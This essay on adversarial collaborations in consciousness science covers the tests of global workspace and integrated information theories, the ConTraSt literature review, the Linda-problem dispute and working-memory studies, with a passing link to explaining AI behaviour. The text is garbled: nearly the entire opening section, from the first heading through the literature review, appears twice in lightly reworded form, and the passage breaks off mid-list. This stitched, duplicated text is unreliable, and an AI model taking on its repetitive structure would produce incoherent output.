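# Adversarial collaborations in consciousness science, and whether they could test explanations of AI behaviour

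## Two theories of consciousness and the tools used to test them

An adversarial collaboration is a study designed jointly by people who disagree. They agree in advance on the experiment, on what each side expects it to show and on what will count against each side. Researchers who favour neither view usually run it. The largest example so far concerns consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a face or feel a pain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the two theories on 256 people, in which some of each theory's predictions failed. The proponents still disagree about what the failures mean. How much such tests can settle also matters for AI, because people who vouch for a model's safety sometimes rely on one of several competing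 explanations of its behaviour.

The two theories are global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT), but there are many others. According to *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* (Bayne, 2025), in 2022 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and in 2024 Robert Kuhn, with a looser scope, counted more than 200. Researchers in the field initially looked for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neuronal mechanisms that together suffice for a given experience. Mudrik (2025) describes a gradual move from that search towards theories that try to explain the correlates.

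### The global workspace

GNWT begins with the observation that much of the brain's work happens without awareness, in specialised circuits that run in parallel, each handling its own kind of information. In this theory, information becomes conscious when its signal spreads beyond its local circuit into a brain-wide network, the workspace, which amplifies it and broadcasts it to the systems for memory, speech, planning and so on. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest joint statement of both theories. Its co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of GNWT, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who represent IIT. According to the paper, the signal enters the workspace about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.

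Entry to the workspace is all or nothing. Activity below a threshold stays local, while activity above it is suddenly amplified across the network, which proponents call ignition. On this account, a picture can go unseen because the signal is too weak to ignite the workspace or because the workspace is still occupied with something else.

The argument for the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, is mainly anatomical. A workspace needs neurons with long axons that connect distant areas in both directions, and such cells are common in prefrontal cortex and in parts of the parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. Tracer studies in monkeys found direct two-way connections between these areas, and imaging suggests that humans have the same pathways. In network analyses, these areas form the centre of a "bow tie", with the sensory areas on the wings. The prefrontal cortex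 is therefore one hub among several in GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues concentrated on it because the two theories differ most there.

Ignition is also brief. Proponents treat it as an update. Once the workspace has taken in a picture, they argue, short-lived changes in the strength of synapses can hold it while firing falls back to baseline. Someone who looks at a face for a second and a half therefore need not show prefrontal activity the whole time. When the face vanishes, the content changes, and a second ignition should follow.

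### Integrated information

IIT instead starts from experience and works toward the brain. Its proponents begin with five axioms, which are properties they take to be true of every possible experience. An experience exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is a single whole, and has definite borders. The proponents then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have the same properties. In IIT, "physical" means having cause-effect power, so a unit must be able to affect other things and be affected by them.

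The theory's central quantity is integrated information, or phi. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, define it as the information specified by a whole that cannot be reduced to what its parts specify. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, give the current standard method for calculating it for a system in a particular state. The method first measures how strongly that state constrains the system's next state (the effect side) and its previous one (the cause side). It then divides the system into parts, cuts the connections between them, and measures how much of that constraint is lost. It repeats this for every possible division to find the one with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss it could cause, which *System Integrated Information* (2022) calls the "weakest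 link". Phi is the loss across that division on the cause or the effect side, whichever is smaller.

Two units are enough to show the idea. Suppose each unit is either on or off, and at every step each one copies the *other* with 75 per cent reliability. Both are on now. The chance that both are on next is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Now cut the links, so that each unit receives a coin toss in place of its neighbour's signal, and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The recipe weights the size of that fall by the original probability:

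0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 / 0.25) ≈ 0.658

In a second pair, each unit instead copies *itself* with the same reliability. The units are not linked, so the cut changes nothing.

| | Each unit copies the other | Each unit copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both stay on | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Same chance after the cut | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Phi | 0.658 | 0 |

The values of phi come from *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), which also covers systems of three units. Three units that copy one another in a single ring have a phi of 0.494, and every arrangement that splits into separate loops has a phi of zero. When both units in a pair start on or both start off, the two pairs have identical next-step probabilities, so observing that step cannot distinguish them. In IIT the difference lies in the wiring, which is why a system's outward behaviour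 does not determine its phi. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) explains that a system whose connections are all feedforward has a phi of zero, whatever it computes.

The mathematics is still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds a condition, differentiation, which roughly means that the system could have done something else. The 2026 calculation for the copying pair takes the lesser of two terms, and the second shrinks to zero as copying becomes perfect. Phi peaks at about 0.747, when the units copy with 77 per cent reliability, and falls to zero for a noiseless pair. Under the 2023 method alone, the noiseless pair would score 2.

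According to IIT, the conscious system is the one with the highest phi among overlapping candidates, and the experience is identical to that system's cause-effect structure. The substrate must therefore persist for as long as the experience lasts. Proponents focus on a region at the back of the brain that they call the posterior "hot zone", made up of areas in the parietal, occipital and lateral temporal lobes. These areas have dense local connections laid out in stacked grids, which proponents expect to yield a high phi. They regard much of the prefrontal cortex as less suitable because its columns are more separate, though they do not rule out that some of it contributes.

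### Core and implementation

Each theory therefore has two layers. The core is the mathematical or computational claim that consciousness is global broadcasting in one theory and maximal integrated information in the other. The implementation is the proposal about which brain areas and signals realise the core. Ferrante and colleagues draw this distinction and say that their experiment tests the implementation, because the core is hard to test directly.

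For IIT, the obstacle is largely one of scale. Computing phi requires knowing how a system would respond from every state it could be in, then going through the possible ways of dividing the system. Two on-off units have four states, thirty have more than a billion, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. For GNWT, scale is less of a problem. Broadcasting means that many other systems can use a given content, but a recording shows only that activity related to the content appears in several places.

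To derive predictions about recordings from a theory's core, its proponents need auxiliary assumptions about instruments, measures or brain areas, such as the claim that phi peaks in the posterior cortex. If a prediction fails, they can give up the assumption and keep the core, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. Proponents of both theories have already changed their positions in this way. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021), in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, point out that GNWT's proponents once treated the P300, an electrical wave that follows a stimulus by about 300 milliseconds or more, as a clear marker of consciousness but have since grown hesitant. IIT's proponents once suggested that frontal areas could interact with posterior ones to generate conscious perception, but now take a different view.

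A successful prediction is ambiguous too, because a result that favours one location supports every theory that places consciousness there. Some higher-order theories, on which a perception becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it, also predict that the content of experience will be found in the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback loops within the sensory areas, focuses on the back of the brain, as IIT does. The gap between IIT's mathematics and anything measurable also left the theory open to attack by the critics who called it pseudoscience in a 2023 open letter.

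### Instruments and measures

No single instrument gives both good coverage and good timing, so the joint experiment used three. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes some seconds after nearby neurons become more active. It covers the whole brain at a scale of millimetres and locates activity well, but it is much too slow to distinguish a brief burst from activity that lasts a second.

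Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, from outside the head, the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. It tracks these fields millisecond by millisecond, but researchers have to infer where in the brain they arose. Because this inference is imprecise, signal from a strong source at the back of the head can leak into the estimate for the front. Ferrante and colleagues could not rule this out for some of their prefrontal signals.

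Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy for clinical reasons. It is precise in both place and time, but only where there is an electrode. Some areas have hundreds of electrodes and others only a handful, so a null result can mean that no electrode was in the right spot.

Researchers often extract high-gamma activity, the part of the electrical signal between 70 and 150 cycles per second, from iEEG recordings. It correlates with the firing of nearby neurons, so they use it as an indirect measure of local activity. Because it combines signals from many cells, it does not reveal what any single neuron is doing.

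Decoding means training a classifier to read from brain signals what a person is seeing, then testing it on signals left out of the training. Guessing would tell faces from objects correctly half the time, and identify a left, right or front view a third of the time. A score reliably above that shows that the brain area carries the information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. IIT's proponents also object that decoding measures what an outside observer can extract, while phi concerns what a system specifies for itself. A failure to decode may only mean that the pattern is too fine for the instrument to detect.

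Phase synchrony measures whether the rhythms in two brain areas keep a steady timing relative to each other. Many neuroscientists take steady timing as a sign that the areas are communicating, but two areas can look synchronised merely because they respond to the same picture at the same moment. Phase is also hard to estimate from signals that sum over large populations of neurons.

A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test could mean that there is no effect or that the data are too limited to detect one. The Bayes factor BF₀₁ helps to separate these cases. It is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is no effect, and a value near 1 means that they support neither hypothesis over the other. Ferrante and colleagues treat 3 as the point where support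 becomes substantial. The value depends on how the analyst specifies the effect, and what a reader should conclude from it also depends on how probable they thought the effect was beforehand. With a BF₀₁ of 5, a reader who began at even odds would move to an 83 per cent probability of no effect, while one who had thought the effect nine times as likely as its absence would move only to 36 per cent.

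### Seen against unseen

For a long time, researchers usually studied consciousness with the contrastive method. They present a stimulus so faintly, or follow it so quickly with a mask, that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others, then compare brain activity between the two. Because the stimulus is the same or nearly the same on every trial, any difference in brain activity is a candidate for the neural correlate of seeing it.

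Comparing seen and unseen trials is confounded because a person who notices the stimulus also judges it, remembers it and usually has to press a button to report it. Some of the difference may also arise earlier, for instance if the person happened to be more attentive on the seen trials. Melloni and colleagues warn that reliance on reports has led researchers to overestimate the true correlates of consciousness. The confound is especially problematic for testing these two theories because the prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in decisions and tasks. GNWT implies extra prefrontal activity on seen trials, but pressing a button would also produce it.

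One remedy is to stop asking participants to report what they see. Another is to vary whether a stimulus matters to the task and look for brain activity that stays the same. The joint experiment used the second method, with pictures that everybody could see plainly. Ferrante and colleagues concede that some critics will object that, without an unseen condition, the recorded activity might reflect processing of the stimulus and not consciousness of it. They reply that they set out to challenge two theories that both make firm claims about plainly visible pictures, and that a failed prediction about such pictures is hard to attribute to a weak signal.

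### What the literature had tested

Two decades of earlier experiments had not reduced the number of competing theories, and Yaron and colleagues looked for the reason. They searched the literature up to October 2019, found 6,938 records and kept 365 papers, which reported 412 experiments. In each paper, the researchers interpreted their brain data in light of at least one of four theories: GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theory. Yaron and colleagues accepted every paper's interpretation, even where they thought it was mistaken. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the peer-reviewed version, *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, in 2022. It used the same sample.

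Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged any theory. In 35 per cent, researchers set out to test a theory's prediction. In 41 per cent, they brought in a theory only when discussing the results, and in the rest they mentioned one in the introduction without deriving a clear hypothesis from it. Seven per cent of the experiments tested predictions from more than one theory. Experiments designed to test a prediction challenged a theory more often than expected, while those interpreted through a theory afterwards did so less often. This pattern would appear if theories chosen after the results tend to fit them.

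The measurements were also quite open to interpretation. Reported timings for the P300 ranged from 130 to 908 milliseconds. The pooled fMRI findings implicated almost the entire brain, but when sorted by the theory each paper favoured, they formed four different maps, each broadly in line with its theory.

In the result that drew most attention, Yaron and colleagues used a classifier to predict which theory each experiment would support from its methodological choices alone. It was right 80.34 per cent of the time. But a guesser who knew only how common each outcome was would have been right 67.64 per cent of the time, so knowing the methods removed roughly two fifths of the errors.

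The classifier mostly picked up the kind of question under study. Of the experiments supporting IIT, 79 per cent compared overall states, such as wakefulness and anaesthesia, while 73 per cent of those supporting GNWT looked at particular contents, such as a word or a face. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, most of the effect disappeared. The classifier did no better than chance on the state studies. On the content studies, it reached 62.71 per cent using only the recording technique, against a chance level of 56.7 per cent. In *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the published review, Cleeremans argues that the finding need not indicate pervasive bias, because the theories do not always target the same aspect of consciousness. I think this explanation fits the numbers better than pervasive bias does.

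## Two theories of consciousness and the tools used to test them

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Before any data come in, they agree on the experiment, what each side predicts, and which results will count against each side. Researchers who champion neither view then usually run the experiment. The largest example so far concerns consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a face or feel a pain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories on 256 people, and some of each theory's predictions failed. The theories' proponents still disagree about what the failures mean. How much such a test can settle also matters for AI safety, because people who vouch for a model's safety sometimes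 rely on an explanation of its behaviour that has rivals.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT) are two of many theories of consciousness. In 2022, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain. In 2024, the American public intellectual Robert Kuhn, using a looser scope, counted more than 200 (Bayne, 2025, *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*). Researchers in the field began with the more modest aim of finding the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neuronal mechanisms that together suffice for a given experience. Mudrik (2025) describes a gradual move from that search towards theories that try to explain the mechanisms.

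### The global workspace

GNWT begins with the observation that much of the brain's work happens without awareness. Many specialised circuits run in parallel, each handling its own kind of information. According to GNWT, a content becomes conscious when its signal spreads beyond the local circuit and enters a brain-wide network, the workspace, which amplifies it and broadcasts it to other systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) says the signal enters the workspace about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. The paper's co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of GNWT, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who advocate IIT, so the protocol is the nearest thing to an agreed statement of both theories.

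On this account, entry to the workspace is all or nothing. Activity stays local unless it crosses a threshold and sets off a sudden amplification across the network, which proponents call ignition. A picture can go unseen because its signal is too weak to ignite the workspace or because the workspace is still occupied by something else.

The argument for the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, is mainly anatomical. A workspace needs neurons with long axons running in both directions between distant areas, and proponents find such cells in the prefrontal cortex and in parts of the parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. Tracer studies in monkeys found direct two-way connections between these areas, and imaging suggests that humans have the same pathways. Network analyses put these areas at the centre of a "bow tie", with lower-level areas on the wings. So the prefrontal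 cortex is one hub among several in GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues concentrated on it because the two theories differ most there.

Ignition is also brief. Proponents treat it as an update to the workspace, after which the brain can hold a picture through short-lived changes in the strength of synapses while firing falls back to baseline. On this view, someone who looks at a face for a second and a half need not show prefrontal activity for that whole time. When the face vanishes, the content changes, and a second ignition should follow.

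### Integrated information

IIT instead starts from experience and works toward the brain. Its proponents identify five properties that they take to be true of every possible experience, which they call axioms. An experience exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is a single whole, and has definite borders. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have the same properties. They count a unit as physical if it has cause-effect power, meaning that other things make a difference to it and it makes a difference to other things.

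The theory's central quantity is integrated information, or phi. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) defines it, in essence, as the information that a whole specifies beyond what its parts specify. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate it for a system in a particular state. The calculation first measures how strongly that state specifies the system's next state (the effect side) and its previous one (the cause side). It then divides the system into parts, cuts the connections between them, and measures how much weaker the specification becomes. It repeats this for every possible division to find the one with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss it could cause, which *System Integrated Information* (2022) calls the system's "weakest link". Phi is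 the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses across that division.

Two units are enough to show the idea. Suppose each unit is either on or off, and at every step each one copies the *other* with 75 per cent reliability. Both are on now. The chance that both are on next is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Now cut the links, so that each unit receives a coin toss in place of its neighbour's signal, and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The recipe weights the size of that fall by the original probability:

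0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 / 0.25) ≈ 0.658

In a second pair, each unit copies *itself* with the same reliability. The units are not linked, so the cut changes nothing.

| | Each unit copies the other | Each unit copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both stay on | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Same chance after the cut | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Phi | 0.658 | 0 |

The values of phi come from *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), which also covers three units. Three units that copy one another in a single ring have a phi of 0.494, while every arrangement that consists of separate loops has a phi of zero. When both units start on or both start off, the two pairs have identical odds for the next step, so nobody could tell the pairs apart by watching that step. Under IIT, phi depends on how the units are wired. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) explains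 that a system whose parts connect only in a feedforward manner also has a phi of zero, whatever it computes.

The mathematics of phi is still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds a further condition, differentiation, which roughly requires that the system could have done something else. The 2026 calculation for the copying pair takes the lesser of two terms, and the second shrinks to zero as copying becomes perfect. Phi peaks at about 0.747, when the units copy with 77 per cent reliability, and is zero for a noiseless pair. Under the 2023 method alone, phi for the noiseless pair would be 2.

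According to IIT, the conscious system is the one with the highest phi among overlapping candidates, and the experience is identical to that system's cause-effect structure. The substrate must therefore stay in place for as long as the experience lasts. Proponents expect areas in the parietal, occipital and lateral temporal lobes to yield a high phi because they have dense local connections in stacked grids, and they call this region the posterior "hot zone". They regard much of the prefrontal cortex as a patchwork of more separate columns and so less suitable, though they do not rule out that some of it contributes.

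### Core and implementation

Each theory therefore has a core and an implementation. The core is the mathematical or computational claim that consciousness is global broadcasting or maximal integrated information, depending on the theory. The implementation is the proposal about which brain areas and signals realise the core. Ferrante and colleagues draw this distinction and say that their experiment tests the implementations, because the cores are hard to test directly.

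For IIT, the obstacle is one of scale. Computing phi requires knowing how a system would respond from every state it could be in, then running through the system's possible divisions. Two on-off units have four states, thirty have more than a billion, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. The obstacle for GNWT is less about scale. Broadcasting means that many other systems can use a content, but a recording shows only that activity related to the content appears in several places.

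Proponents need auxiliary assumptions to get from a theory's core to a prediction about recordings. These are claims about instruments, measures or brain areas, such as the claim that phi peaks in the posterior cortex. If the prediction fails, proponents can give up the assumption and keep the core, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. Proponents of both theories have revised such claims before. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database* that GNWT's proponents once treated the P300, an electrical wave that follows a stimulus by about 300 milliseconds or more, as a clear marker of consciousness but have since grown hesitant. IIT's proponents once suggested that frontal areas could interact with posterior ones to generate conscious perception, but they now take a different view.

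A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because a result that favours one location supports every theory that puts consciousness there. Some higher-order theories, on which a perception becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it, also place the content of experience in the prefrontal cortex. Recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback loops within the sensory areas, emphasises the back of the brain, as IIT does. The gap between IIT's mathematics and anything measurable also made the theory easier to criticise for those who called it pseudoscience in a 2023 open letter.

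### Instruments and measures

No single instrument gives both good coverage and good timing, so the joint experiment used three. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes a few seconds after nearby neurons become more active. It can show where activity happens across the whole brain at a scale of millimetres, but it is much too slow to distinguish a brief burst from activity that lasts a second.

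Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, from outside the head, the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. It tracks these fields millisecond by millisecond, but researchers have to infer where in the brain they arose. This inference is imprecise, so a strong source at the back of the head can leak into the estimate for the front. Ferrante and colleagues could not exclude this for some of their prefrontal signals.

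Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed, for clinical reasons, inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy. It is precise in both place and time, but only where there is an electrode. Some areas have hundreds of electrodes and others only a handful, so a null result can mean that no electrode was in the right place.

Researchers often use iEEG to measure high-gamma activity, the part of the electrical signal between 70 and 150 cycles per second. Because it correlates with the firing of nearby neurons, they use it as a proxy for local activity. It combines signals from many cells, so it cannot be used to tell what any single neuron is doing.

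Decoding means training a classifier to identify what a person is seeing from their brain signals, then testing it on new signals. Guessing would correctly tell faces from objects half the time, and a left, right or front view a third of the time. A score reliably above chance shows that the recorded area carries the information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. IIT's proponents also object that phi concerns what a system specifies for itself, while decoding measures what an outside observer can extract. A failure to decode may only mean that the pattern is too fine for the instrument to detect.

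Phase synchrony measures whether the rhythms in two brain areas keep a steady timing relative to each other, which many neuroscientists take as a sign that the areas are communicating. But two areas can look synchronised merely because they respond to the same picture at the same moment, and phase is hard to estimate from signals that sum over large populations of neurons.

The Bayes factor helps interpret null results. A non-significant result on an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish the absence of an effect from too little data to detect one. The Bayes factor BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable under no effect. Values near 1 provide little evidence either way, and Ferrante and colleagues treat 3 as the point where support becomes substantial. The value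 depends on how the analyst specifies the effect, and the conclusion also depends on how probable the effect seemed beforehand. Given a BF₀₁ of 5, a reader who began at even odds would move to an 83 per cent probability of no effect, while one who had thought an effect nine times as likely as no effect would move only to 36 per cent.

### Seen against unseen

For a long time, researchers usually studied consciousness with the contrastive method. They present a stimulus so faintly, or follow it so quickly with a mask, that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others. Then they compare brain activity between the two kinds of trial. Because the stimulus is the same or nearly so, any difference in brain activity is a candidate for the neural correlate of seeing it.

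A person who notices the stimulus also judges it, remembers it and usually has to press a button about it, so the difference between seen and unseen trials also includes the brain activity involved in doing so. Some of the difference may also arise earlier, for instance if the person happened to be more attentive on the seen trials. Melloni and colleagues warn that relying on reports leads researchers to overestimate the true correlates of consciousness. The confound is especially problematic for this pair of theories because the prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in decisions and tasks. GNWT implies extra prefrontal activity on seen trials, but the demands of reporting would produce it too.

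One remedy is to stop asking participants to report what they see. Another is to vary whether a stimulus matters to the task and look for brain activity that stays the same. The joint experiment used the second method, with pictures that everybody could see plainly. Ferrante and colleagues concede that, without an unseen condition, the activity they recorded might reflect processing of the stimulus and not consciousness of it. But they argue that they set out to challenge two theories, both of which make firm claims about plainly visible pictures, and that a failed prediction there is hard to attribute to a weak signal.

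### What the literature had tested

Two decades of earlier experiments had not reduced the number of competing theories, and Yaron and colleagues tried to find out why. They searched the literature up to October 2019, found 6,938 records and kept 365 papers, which reported 412 experiments. Each paper interpreted its brain data in light of at least one of four theories: GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theory. Yaron and colleagues accepted every paper's interpretation, even where they thought it mistaken. The peer-reviewed version, *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022 and covers the same number of experiments.

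Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged any theory. Researchers set out to test a theory's prediction in 35 per cent of the experiments. In 41 per cent they brought in a theory only when discussing the results, and in the rest they mentioned one in the introduction without deriving a clear hypothesis from it. Just 7 per cent of the experiments tested the predictions of more than one theory. Experiments that began with a prediction challenged a theory more often than expected, and those linked to a theory only afterwards did so less often than expected. This is the pattern we would see if researchers tend to choose a theory that fits the results they already have.

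The measurements also left considerable room for interpretation. Reported timings for the P300 ranged from 130 to 908 milliseconds. The pooled fMRI findings implicated almost the entire brain, but grouping them by the theory each paper favoured produced four different maps, each broadly in line with its theory.

In their review, Yaron and colleagues used a classifier to predict which theory each experiment would support from its methodological choices alone. It was right 80.34 per cent of the time. Guessing based only on how common each outcome was would have been right 67.64 per cent of the time, so knowing the methods removed roughly two fifths of the errors.

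The classifier mostly picked up the kind of question under study. Of the experiments supporting IIT, 79 per cent compared overall states, such as wakefulness against anaesthesia, while 73 per cent of those supporting GNWT looked at particular contents, such as a word or a face. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, most of the effect went away. Within the state studies the classifier did not significantly beat chance, and within the content studies it reached 62.71 per cent against a chance level of 56.7 when given only the recording technique. These analyses used fewer experiments, and the content analysis left out IIT because too few of the content studies concerned it, so they are weak evidence that no bias exists. Still, they fit Cleeremans's reading in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the published review, that the theories do not always target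 the same aspect of consciousness and that the classifier's success need not indicate pervasive bias. This reading is less critical of the researchers but no better for the field, because an IIT study of anaesthesia and a GNWT study of masked words can hardly contradict each other.

Three of the review's four authors, Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik, also helped lead the joint experiment, so they had some stake in showing a need for it. But their database is open for anyone to check, and *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) found in a separate survey that most publications dealt with a single theory. Melloni told The New York Times (2025), "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas."

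Even the 35 per cent who set out to test a prediction had not necessarily committed to it in public. In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated public record of their hypotheses, methods and criteria for success or failure before they analyse the decisive data, so that outsiders can separate what the team planned from what it found along the way. Rosenberg and Finn (2022) observe that publishing a predictive model with its features and weights has much the same effect, since other groups can then test it on new data.

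Some methodologists doubt that planned tests should rank above unplanned ones. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, argue that an unplanned test of a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can be more convincing than a planned one. Preregistration also commits only the researchers who register the study. A laboratory that favours GNWT can preregister a careful test of IIT and run it exactly as planned, and IIT's proponents can still say that their theory never implied the prediction.

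## Adversarial collaboration in psychology, 1988 to 2023

An adversarial collaboration makes that reply harder to give, because the theory's own proponents agree to the prediction before anyone sees the data. Psychologists have occasionally worked this way since the 1980s, and four of their disputes show what the method can settle.

### Goal setting

In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied motivation at work, had published conflicting findings on whether it helps to let people take part in choosing a demanding goal. In Erez's studies, people who had taken part were more committed to the goal and performed better, while in Latham's, people did about as well when someone assigned them the goal.

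Edwin Locke, a goal-setting researcher whom both trusted, acted as mediator. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) listed the differences between the two laboratories' procedures and designed four experiments to test them. The main cause of the conflicting results was what the experimenter said to people with an assigned goal. Erez's experimenters had stated the goal in a few words, while Latham's had also explained the reason for it, an approach the three called "tell and sell". When the goal came with a reason, taking part in choosing it made little difference. Both sets of findings were sound, because the two laboratories had assigned goals in different ways.

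### The Linda problem

The name "adversarial collaboration" comes from a dispute over a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is a conjunction error, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged by how closely Linda resembled their image of each category, which they called representativeness.

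The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was partly to blame. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" does in an invitation. He asked separate groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. On average they estimated that 132 were "bank tellers" and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

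Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report the joint study that followed, with Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would rule out the either-group reading and so remove the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would persist. Both expected the error to disappear if "who are" replaced "and are". Mellers then collected the data, asking different groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description.

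In the first experiment, each student also judged an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. The error appeared with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, but also with "who are", which neither man had expected. They had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the filler, and the error disappeared with "and are" but not with "and". Kahneman added five fillers and asked students to rank the categories before estimating, and the error came back.

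| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Nobody had predicted that the fillers would matter so much. Both men agreed that a filler leads people to compare categories, and that comparison makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman considered the ambiguity hypothesis "conclusively rejected", because "and" and "and are" gave the same results whenever a filler was present. He suggested that people who see one description alone think about it more carefully, but admitted that he thought of this explanation after the fact. The explanation implied that a mildly distracting second task should bring the error back, which they did not test.

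Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mostly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and barely changed the one for "and are". An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. He thought it was too early to dismiss ambiguity as an explanation, but conceded that it was only one factor. Kahneman conceded that people had overridden representativeness under some conditions in the experiments.

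In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" on 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The replication found no support for the ambiguity hypothesis. The error occurred for Linda but not for James, a second character from the 2001 study, for whom results had already varied between experiments. So Kahneman seems to have been right about the wording, but Hertwig's concern that the result depends on the choice of materials still stands.

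### Kahneman's rules

Kahneman had drafted a protocol for such disputes, and the three researchers revised it based on their experience. It advises scholars tempted to write a critique to propose joint research instead. If their differences are deep, the two sides should ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, coordinating the work, settling disagreements and collecting the data. If they disagree about unpublished findings, the first study should include a replication that both accept.

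Before the study, each side should look for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and say how it would interpret results that go against it. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. The parties should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may propose a further experiment, because people who dislike a result commonly draw on, in the protocol's words, a "fount of hindsight wisdom".

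The remaining rules cover publication. All parties sign one article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data, has the casting vote on where to publish, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, since delays cause conflict.

Mellers and colleagues judged success by surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test, rather than by agreement. They thought editors should require opponents to collaborate before, or instead of, trading replies. They also believed their method was new. The journal's *Erratum* (2001) explains that Locke later told them it was good but not new, and pointed them to the 1988 paper. The team behind the consciousness experiment later added preregistration to the protocol.

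### Three theories of working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep a small amount of information in mind while using it. Researchers have long disagreed about whether remembering something and thinking about something else draw on the same limited resource. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018) tested three theories in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, with proponents of each on the team.

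- Robert Logie's side holds that the mind has separate components for storing and processing, so the two should interfere little as long as the list to remember is short enough.
- Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos argue that both depend on attention, which can do only one thing at a time. Memories fade while attention is busy and recover when it is free, so what matters is the share of time that the other task takes up.
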